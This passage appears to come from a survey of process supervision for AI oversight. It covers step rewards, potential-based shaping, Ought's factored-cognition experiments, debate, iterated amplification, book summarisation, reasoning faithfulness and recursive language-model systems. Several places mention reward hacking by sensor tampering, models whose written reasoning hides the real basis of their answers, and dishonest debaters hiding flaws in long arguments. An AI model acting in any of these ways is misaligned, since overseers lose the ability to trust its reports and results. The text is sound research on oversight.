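If the model is no better than chance, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response. They prove that in the worst case, no method of training on outcome rewards can improve much on the starting model's overall error without this exponential growth in the training required. With a reward after each token showing whether the response is still correct, the training required grows roughly linearly with length, because the learner has to find only one token at a time. In their simulations, outcome rewards left the success rate at zero on prompts where it started near zero, while process rewards raised it.

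So in these models, process supervision has the greatest advantage on problems the learner almost never solves by itself. But the process reward has to be accurate, and when only one response is correct, whoever provides that reward effectively knows the answer already, as the teacher in the parity puzzle did.

### Making step rewards out of results

A designer who can observe only results can still construct a reward for every step. One way is to have a reference policy, such as the model before training, finish the task many times from a given point. The average result of these continuations, called roll-outs, estimates the value of that point. A step's advantage is the reference policy's expected result after the step minus its expected result before it. Some process reward models for language models estimate this advantage, so their step labels come from results.

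Suppose a model can solve a maths problem by a routine method or by an unusual substitution. The reference policy tries each half the time. It succeeds with the routine method 90% of the time, which is the best any policy could do because the remaining failures are due to chance. It succeeds with the substitution only 20% of the time because it usually misses the right last step. A model that took that step would always succeed with the substitution. Overall, the reference policy succeeds 55% of the time.

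| | Routine method | Substitution with the right last step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result after choosing the method | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected result after the last step | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Advantages of the two steps | +0.35 and 0 | −0.35 and +0.8 |
| Sum of the advantages | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the expected results | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Each sum of advantages equals the final success rate minus the reference policy's 0.55. The value in the middle cancels, because one step's advantage adds it and the next subtracts it. The same thing happens over any number of steps. If J(π) is the new policy's expected result and J(μ) is the reference policy's, then

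J(π) − J(μ) = expected sum of A(s, a) over the steps that π takes,

where A(s, a) is the reference policy's advantage for action *a* in situation *s*. This is the performance difference lemma, which researchers usually credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the largest sum of advantages is also the one with the best results. Training on the full sum is therefore still outcome optimisation, even though every step gets its own number.

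Jia and colleagues use the lemma to show that any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards if the estimates are accurate enough. They also prove that using the expected results themselves as step rewards, as some developers do, can lead to a worse policy. This happens in the last row of the table, where adding up expected results favours the routine method because the sum counts the promising position after the first step as well as the final result.

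### How far ahead the learner has to look

Now suppose training maximises each advantage separately, without counting later ones. The learner chooses the routine method, whose advantage is +0.35 compared with −0.35 for the substitution, and succeeds 90% of the time. This is better than the reference policy's 55%, but the substitution would have worked every time. In general, choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step gives one step of policy improvement. The new policy does at least as well as the reference policy, but it chooses each action as if the reference policy would finish the task.

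Repeating the process changes this. If training also covers situations in which the model has begun the substitution, the improved policy takes the right last step there. Using that policy as the new reference raises the value of beginning the substitution from 0.2 to 1.0, so the model learns to choose the substitution in the next round. Information about results has moved back one step, even though no round counted a later reward. So a one-step horizon doesn't keep results out of training if the designer keeps recalculating the step rewards from the latest policy's results.

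Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, calculate how far ahead training has to look when its value estimates are imperfect. If the estimates equal the best policy's values, one step is enough. This is why an exact exit bonus fixed the robot's choice of door in Dietterich's example. The bonus was minus the remaining distance, which is the best policy's value at each door. If the estimates are off by ε, looking one step ahead can lead to a loss on the order of γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. Looking *k* steps ahead lowers the possible loss to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

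With γ at 0.99, and leaving out constants, the loss is about 99ε when looking one step ahead, 9.5ε for ten steps and 1.5ε for fifty. In simulated control tasks, Sun and colleagues' method of looking several steps ahead learned better policies than the one-step method. An overseer who wants a short horizon therefore needs to judge accurately where each step will lead, since small errors can add up over a long task.

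### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Advantages are an instance of a more general way to add step rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole attempt, as the values did in the table, so the bonuses do not change which policy is best. Adding these bonuses is called potential-based shaping. If the potential is the reference policy's value, the expected reward for each step is that step's advantage.

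Bonuses that do not come from a potential are riskier. If a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for every move towards the exit and nothing for moving away, the robot can collect more reward by walking back and forth than by leaving. With a potential equal to minus the distance to the exit and no discount, every move away subtracts 1, so a round trip adds nothing. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that did not come from a potential. They also proved that, if the designer has no further knowledge of the task, only potential-based bonuses and rescaling the reward are guaranteed not to make a worse policy score best.

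A potential can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several common algorithms, using a potential has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. This helps if the potential is a good guess at the true values, but the learner still moves toward the same policy.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who wants process supervision to prevent reward hacking. If tampering with a sensor is the best way to raise the measured result, it remains the best way after shaping, because the bonuses cancel. To remove the incentive, a designer has to change which policy is best, either by using step rewards that do not come from a potential or by cutting off later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues do both by combining approval with myopic optimisation. But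 Ng and colleagues' guarantee then no longer applies, and the system may lose good strategies that the overseer does not recognise.

The theorems about how many attempts a learner needs don't help with this choice because, like the earlier results on intermediate labels, they assume the feedback is correct. Jia and colleagues' regression would recover step rewards equally well from a faulty measure or a good one, and with a faulty measure, efficient learning would mean that the system learns to tamper in fewer attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards when badly specified, so extra feedback can also give a system more to exploit.

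## Experiments with people who each see one piece

The theorems in the last two sections assume the task is already divided into steps. Whether hard thinking can be divided into pieces that make sense separately is an empirical question. Ought tested factored cognition with people in 2018 and 2019 because it thought language models were too weak for open-ended reasoning.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought asked volunteer programmers to solve problems in relay. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then left both to a new programmer who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

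In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 players worked on 40 problems for a total of 48 hours and solved four. They estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, but the time was divided very unevenly. Only 25 problems had a chain of more than five players, so the other 15 got at most 50 minutes each. Some attempts may therefore have failed only because the players ran out of time.

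The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. It failed on a bug in a single line of code, which nobody found because each newcomer had only ten minutes to understand both the problem and the program. Independent attempts at each step, as in the voting example earlier, might have caught a bug like this, but in the relay every player built on the same code.

One player, commenting on the write-up, recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. As factored cognition predicts, this player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. But the work couldn't always be separated this way. Finding a bug, for instance, often required knowledge of both the problem and the code.

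Ought (2018) acknowledged in a progress report that some players could not have solved these problems alone either, so it is hard to attribute the failures to the relay. Ought also did not rigorously compare the relay with people working by themselves. Goldhaber, who led the project, later wrote that he didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

### Trees of questions

Every player in a relay can see the whole problem, so a relay doesn't quite match the hypothesis. Ought's other experiments used Mosaic, a web app in which each participant sees one question and can either answer it or send smaller questions to other people. The answers come back up the tree of questions until someone can answer the original one.

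In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, most of them on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, and the groups solved only a few in the hour they had. Ought was confident that groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time, but it didn't show this. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write.

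By March 2019, Ought had stopped asking people to produce answers this way. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge used the same process to decide which answer was honest.

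These trees also grew large. If every judge asks three questions and the questions go five levels deep, the tree needs 364 judgements. Ought worked on one tree for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without getting an answer to the top question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that people playing to win would develop good ways of dividing questions, but many of their strategies suited only album reviews and the rules of the game. It concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full time. The hypothesis is that good decompositions exist, but these experiments also tested whether people could find them. The failures could therefore have happened because good decompositions don't exist or because the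 players didn't find them.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment of this kind did not require participants to work out how to split up the task. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had its own staff, acting as experts, read film reviews by Roger Ebert, make a clearly true or clearly false claim about each review, and write the best short argument for it. Another expert added quotations from the review as rebuttals. Participants then rated how likely a single step of the argument was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps.

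The arguments came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and opposing quotations. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations, making about four steps per argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
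| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Right overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 2, the method got 34 of 49 claims right. Coin tosses would get between about 18 and 31 right 95% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that the method works if Ought had not chosen the rules after seeing the data. At least four people rated each step, and Ought chose which of their ratings to use and how high that rating had to be. For the depth 2 column, it used roughly the lowest rating and rejected a step if that was below 23%. A less extreme rule used a rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to exceed 50%. Under that rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed, so the method got 28 of 49 right, which is hardly better than guessing.

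The results depended heavily on the rule because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average rating for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2, so there was little evidence that dividing an argument further helped.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the less extreme rule, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but none gave the politics as the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The rebutting expert could see the gap but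 could only quote the review, and no quotation could point out the missing evidence.

In another case, the false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the activists were immature adults, since one had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered across the text, and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. The judge's decision was reasonable given how little of the review they could see, and more careful judges would have made the same mistake for the same reason.

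Ought pointed out other limitations. The same person wrote each claim and its argument, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgements that participants said were affected. Ought planned to try larger trees and longer texts. In a later comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the alignment writer Wei Dai said the results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up, which he could not find. Ought's later work moved to language models.

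### Small tasks and fixed workflows

Researchers in crowdsourcing, the practice of handing out work to many people online, had been dividing tasks for years for practical reasons. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared whole tasks with the same tasks in pieces. Each of the 110 participants did one of three kinds of task: adding up a ten-item receipt, sorting seven lines by how many odd numbers each contained, or transcribing 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the divided versions, participants added one item at a time to a running total, compared two lines at a time, or transcribed five short clips.

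The divided tasks took longer overall, except in transcription, where people given the whole recording already paused it to work in parts. People made fewer errors in all three tasks when the work was divided. In the statistical model, the error rate for uninterrupted arithmetic fell from about 10% to 5%. Participants found the pieces easier, and 77% preferred them. Cheng and colleagues interrupted some tasks eight times with small sums. Interruptions seemed to slow people down on whole tasks but not on divided ones, although the evidence was weak (p < 0.10).

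This is better evidence than Ought's that splitting tasks can improve accuracy, but it comes from much easier tasks. They had obvious divisions and clearly correct answers, and each participant did all the pieces alone, so nobody had to explain anything to another participant. Cheng and colleagues note that many complex tasks lack such an obvious structure.

Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied more complex work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 crowd workers in six teams that were building websites according to workflows, which set out the tasks and their order in advance. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when they learned something new. Retelny and colleagues suggest that fixed workflows may be fundamentally limited for complex work, which requires people to adapt as they go. Six case studies can't establish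 such a general limit, but they give a reason to prefer Ought's trees, where a worker can ask a new question at any point, over a list of subtasks written before the work begins.

### From people to models

If judges who could read only 650 characters reliably picked the honest expert, that would show the task can be divided, and the same division could work for a model that does each piece as well as people do. Failures are less informative than successes, because a group may fail when the task can't be divided, when nobody has found the right division yet, or when people find it hard to work in a group. Ought's experiments also had few participants and few completed tasks.

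Some of the difficulties are specific to people. A relay player could spend all ten minutes reading notes that a current language model would process in seconds. Players needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next person instead of pushing on with it themselves, whereas a developer can put that instruction in every prompt. A tree with thousands of questions is impractical for 22 volunteers but not for a computer. However, Cheng and colleagues think that writing down running totals may have helped because it reduced the work people had to do in their heads. A model that already writes out its reasoning may gain less from this.

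Other difficulties could be as bad or worse for models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) adapts crowdsourcing methods to link calls to a language model, and cites findings that about 30% of crowd workers' output was of low quality and that small changes in the instructions affected their responses. Requesters could give the same task to several people, whereas copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake. A model that sees only the words "kids" and "brats" has no more evidence about the activists' ages than a person who sees only those words.

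### Arguments that nobody can fault

The structure of long arguments causes another problem, which would affect even a judge with perfect memory. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after running debates between people at OpenAI. In a debate, two debaters defend different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can always win by pointing to the flaw in a false argument, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that the honest one knows it is flawed but can't say where.

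Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges that, as far as anyone can tell, are equally likely to contain one. In each step of the argument, the debater claims that one range contains no factor. Exactly one step is false, so each has a 99% chance of being true, and a judge who sees only one step has good reason to accept it. Ought's rule rejects an argument only if some step looks weak, so all 100 steps and the false conclusion would pass.

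Neither debater can name the false step, so questioning the dishonest one doesn't help. If the question is about a number, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but a question about physics or economic policy may have no such shortcut.

A judge who is 99% sure of each of the 100 steps could take the small doubts into account. If the steps were independent, all of them would hold only about 37% of the time, as in the 100-step task earlier, so the judge would reject the argument. But the judge would also have to reject a sound 100-step argument when they were just as sure of each step.

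Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a way to avoid this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give every range 99%. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

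"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, instead of the enormous amount it might take to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. This holds only if the argument for a true claim is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely change the probability of the conclusion.

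The condition matters because an estimator could give 99% to every step of a sound 100-step argument, which would bring the probability of the conclusion down to 37%. The prover could correctly object that any one of these estimates is too low, but an error of one percentage point is very hard to demonstrate. An argument that needs only most of its 100 pieces of evidence to hold is stable, since taking a point off each makes almost no difference. A calculation that fails if any of its 100 lines is wrong is not stable when the estimates can be off by a point, but if they can be off by only a hundredth of a point, its conclusion keeps a probability of about 99%.

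## Language models that solve a task through subtasks

A program can run a tree of questions like Ought's by calling a language model once for each question. In each call, the model gets only the text that the program supplies, and the program passes the model's answer on to other calls.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In one call, the model splits the question into two subquestions about when each band formed. It answers "1996" and "2004" in two separate calls, neither of which includes the original question. The last call includes the original question and both dates, and the model answers yes.

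The builder of such a system has to decide who or what splits the task, what information each call receives, how to combine the answers and what to check. Here the model splits the task and combines the answers, and nothing checks the dates. In other systems, a programmer fixes the split in advance, or several calls answer the same subquestion and the system takes the most common answer.

Most of the systems in this section split a task only at run time, using models that developers had already trained end to end. Such experiments can show that a task divides into pieces a model can do, but not that feedback on the pieces would have been enough to train the model. The two earliest systems did train models on the pieces.

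### Iterated amplification

Ought's trees grew large because people had to keep splitting each question until someone could answer the pieces directly. Iterated amplification avoids this by training a model on the smaller questions first, so each new question needs only one level of splitting.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a procedure in which a person takes a question, asks the model a few subquestions and works out an answer from its replies. The model is then trained to give that answer without subquestions. At first its replies are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too.

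They tested this on five algorithmic tasks. One is like repeating the same shuffle of 64 cards and asking where a certain card ends up after *k* shuffles, for *k* up to 63. To find where a card is after 12 shuffles, the decomposer asks where it is after 6, and then where a card in that position goes after 6 more. If the number is odd, the decomposer looks up one extra shuffle. The decomposer can answer questions about two or three shuffles without the model's help. After the model learns those, the decomposer can use it for 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

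The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. It needed so few calls because a second model learned to imitate how the decomposer splits questions and combines answers, and then produced the rest of the training data.

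However, a program written for each task, not a person, split the problems into subtasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. As in the parity puzzle, someone had to know a correct way to divide the problem before training began.

The method is meant for harder tasks, such as comparing two designs for a public transit system, where new data on results would arrive only after about ten years. A person could ask the model about each design's cost, usefulness and risks, and then decide how to weigh the answers. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the single copy can still learn from them. But errors can also pass from one level to the next. In the card task, the decomposer's accuracy at each level was slightly lower than the model's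 accuracy one level down, because the decomposer needed several of the model's answers to be right at once.

The trained model answers directly, and may do so in a completely different way from the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues want this flexibility because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But this form of iterated amplification therefore supervises the process only during training, and a user of the finished model gets an answer with no steps to inspect.

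### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simpler version of this idea with real text and human judges in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise whole books. Their training books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words.

A fixed program cuts each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarises each passage, then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually repeats this twice more to get one summary of the book. Along with each passage, the model gets as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit.

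For training, people either wrote a summary of one piece themselves or chose the better of two that the model had written. The model first learned to imitate the human-written summaries, then trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model that predicted people's choices. Each summary was its own training episode, and no reward passed from one to another. People compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so they were judging the step itself. This was therefore process supervision in which each step was one summary and the optimisation horizon ended with that summary.

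Splitting the task saved a great deal of labour. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a typical subtask took. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time they spent on 100,000 examples and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

The evaluation used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

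Feedback on parts of the task improved the summaries of whole books. Readers rated the largest model's summaries significantly higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, although reinforcement learning also used more data. A model trained only on one group of passages from the opening of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level of summary. This supports the idea that short training tasks can prepare a model for much longer ones.

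Although the individual pieces were good, ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to errors that accumulate from level to level. The judges couldn't catch these errors during training. If a passage summary named the wrong murderer and the next summary repeated the name, the second summary still matched its input. Wu and colleagues considered letting judges consult the original text, but decided against it because of the model's short context and the extra complexity.

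Other mistakes came from cutting the context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model, which had only the passage, wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". Splitting a text can also lose information entirely. If resentment builds up through dozens of small hints, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the later calls never see them. Ought's film review posed the same problem because the clues to the activists' age were scattered across the text.

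Training on the higher levels was also difficult. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues found no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They did find that when the summaries from one level were incoherent, people agreed less about which summary was better at the next level, which made the feedback there less reliable.

Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with end-to-end training on whole books, because they thought such training would probably be infeasible with the methods they had. The study therefore doesn't measure how much splitting the task reduced quality. Newer models can process an entire novel at once, so the split they needed in 2021 is no longer necessary.

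### Repairing one step at a time

Models of that period often failed to combine answers they could give separately. In 2022, Press and colleagues looked at questions for which a model could answer every subquestion, and found that it still got about 40% of the full questions wrong. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) cite this finding in *Iterated Decomposition*. They built question-answering systems for Elicit, Ought's research assistant, mainly to extract facts about randomised trials.

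The method is similar to debugging. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers with known answers, and searches the record of calls for the step that failed. The developer then rewrites that step or splits it further, and tries again. The starting point already had two steps, with one model picking the most relevant paragraph and another answering from it.

| Task | Before | After | Answers tested |
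|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

Splitting the reasoning more finely doesn't explain all of these large improvements. On the second task, a better way of picking paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and the rest of the gain came from showing the model an expert's worked examples. The same two changes raised accuracy on the third task from 38% to 55% and then to 69%, with no new split designed for those papers.

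The placebo task shows more clearly what kind of split helped. The team combined the answers from two methods to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. The first followed the way a researcher might read the paper, by listing the trial's groups, describing each one and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. The second applied the question to each paragraph separately and pooled the answers. Together they raised accuracy from 71% to 98% on 48 papers, but almost all of the improvement came from going through every paragraph. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was 94% accurate, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

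So the split that worked mainly helped the model use the whole paper, and the one that resembled expert reasoning added little. This weakens the link between splitting a task for accuracy and splitting it so that a supervisor can follow the reasoning, two aims Reppert and colleagues say they tried to balance.

The developers also had the correct answers throughout development. When a final answer was wrong, they traced the error back to the faulty step, and in that sense did the credit assignment by hand. This is good evidence that people can repair a system whose steps they can read. It is less relevant to a thirty-year forecast, where nobody would have a correct answer to show that there was an error to look for.

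Reppert and colleagues thought that process supervision was ahead of outcome-based training in 2023 because language models were weak and complex tasks needed several model calls. They expected outcome-based training to overtake it eventually unless developers got much better tools for building and checking large decompositions.

### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Inspecting a model's steps is useful only if its answer depends on them. A model may decide on an answer for reasons it doesn't write down, and then produce a chain of thought that seems to support it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether splitting a question into parts makes a model's reasoning more faithful.

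They compared three ways of prompting the same model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The first is ordinary chain of thought, in which the model reasons freely before it answers. In the second, the model writes subquestions and answers them all in one context, where it can still see the original question. In the third, the model answers the subquestions in separate calls, as in the example with the two bands.

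| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

For the second row, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step, write the rest of the reasoning and answer again. With chain of thought, fewer than 10% of answers changed, which suggests that the model often didn't rely on what it had written. Answers depended much more on the reasoning when it consisted of subquestions. The test is imperfect because a model that notices and corrects the mistake will also keep its original answer.

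For the last row, the user's message said that a particular wrong answer was probably correct. In the samples the researchers examined, the model's reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, even when the model followed it. Separate contexts helped a lot because the calls that answered the subquestions had no access to the suggestion. The last call did have access, which may explain the remaining 9.2 points. Writing subquestions in a single context did worse than ordinary chain of thought, so the benefit in this test came from hiding information, not from the question-and-answer format.

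The three methods did not clearly differ on another kind of bias. When the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", accuracy changed by less than three points under each method.

Hiding information also made the model less accurate than it was with chain of thought. Given examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought added about 6 points, and separate contexts added only 2. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and when a call couldn't answer one, the model sometimes asked it again. A supervisor who wants steps that can be judged separately would have lost about 4 points of accuracy in this experiment. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't know how the trade-off would change if a model were trained to work this way, and they tested only one model, from 2023.

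### A million moves in Towers of Hanoi

Separate contexts are less of a handicap when each subtask needs very little information. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, studies an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more discs.

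Meyerson and colleagues call a model separately for every move. Their system works like this:

1. The program gives the model the current position, and the model returns one move and the position that results.
2. The program discards any reply with warning signs, such as the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps asking until one reply has a set number of votes more than any other.
4. It makes the winning move and passes the new position to the next call.

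No call sees the earlier moves, so each call's input stays short throughout. The program discards malformed replies, whereas developers usually try to extract whatever is useful from them. It does this because a model that gets the format wrong has often made a reasoning mistake too. Discarding these replies also helps prevent several calls from making the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

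The repeated calls cost less than one might expect. If each reply is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead would get the whole puzzle right about 99% of the time, even if all the wrong replies agreed. That takes about four calls per move, or a little over four million in total. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more calls per move. The system solved the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

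This result shows that language models can carry out a very long procedure, but the puzzle is unusually easy to divide. A well-known method alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Each call needs to know only where the discs are and whether the smallest one has just moved, and it doesn't have to plan ahead.

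Because the method is known, each position also has one correct next move, so the program can count votes by matching identical replies. Two good summaries of a chapter will rarely be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could group replies with the same meaning, but a group of summaries that all leave out the same clue would still win the vote.

They take the division into steps as given and call finding good divisions automatically an open question. They acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but say they are testing whether language models can carry out many steps reliably. For voting to work, the correct reply to each step has to be more likely than any particular wrong one. That is a reasonable assumption for moving a disc, but a much less safe one for Byrnes's aeroplane designer, who has to choose the next useful email from a million plausible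 ones.

### Models that choose the split

In more recent systems, the model often decides how to divide the work as it goes. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that stores very long inputs outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, measure it or extract parts, and can send any part to another model call with a question about it. It then uses the replies to decide what to look at next.

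Unlike OpenAI's book summariser, this system can return to the original text at any time. A model could look up the rest of the scene to work out what "her hand" meant, but only if it detected the ambiguity.

In the paper's tests, a recursive version of GPT-5 consistently beat ordinary GPT-5 once the input was longer than about 16,000 tokens. Much of the advantage comes from searching the text with code. A version that couldn't call other models also handled inputs beyond the usual limit and did better than most alternatives. Calling other models helped most when nearly every part of the input mattered, as in OOLONG, a benchmark that requires combining information from across a long text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recursive system built on the smaller GPT-5-mini outperformed ordinary GPT-5 on difficult long inputs, at a lower cost per question.

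The approach also helped with long reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems whose parts depend on one another, a recursive version of GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.2 alone. This result is more relevant to factored cognition than results on searching long documents, because the model has to work out how to divide the problem.

By default, the system allows only one level of splitting, so the models that the main model calls can't make further calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and allowed deeper recursion. With deeper recursion, the models made redundant calls, took far longer and often stopped producing answers in the right format. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) points out that the system collects its findings in an unstructured store and has no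 stopping rule that follows from how it works. The lack of such a rule may explain part of the difficulty.

These systems mostly use existing models without further training, but *Recursive Language Models* also describes training a small model to work this way on a task of finding and reproducing passages. What the model learned carried over to inputs longer than those it was trained on.

Everyday office work is a harder test because there is no standard way to divide it. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 104 tasks, such as researching a topic on the web and then writing a report. The model splits each request into at most six subtasks. Each subtask gets the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the detailed record of the steps that produced them. At the end, the model combines the results, checks the output against the original request and fixes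 any defects it finds.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the system without the splitting, without the final check, and without either. All four versions used the same model, GLM-5.2, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria:

| | Without a final check | With a final check |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided task | 0.771 (28 minutes) | 0.804 (30 minutes) |
| Task split into subtasks | 0.804 (38 minutes) | 0.821 (54 minutes) |

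Splitting the task and checking the whole product each improved the score by the same amount, but checking added only 2 minutes to the average task, while splitting added about 10. Using both gave the best score and took almost twice as long as using neither.

The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. When tasks were not divided, the final check apparently led to repairs in only about four of the 104 tasks (3.9%). Yet the number of tasks that scored zero fell from nine to two, so repairs alone probably don't account for the improvement. The simplest version also beat the full system on 12 tasks.

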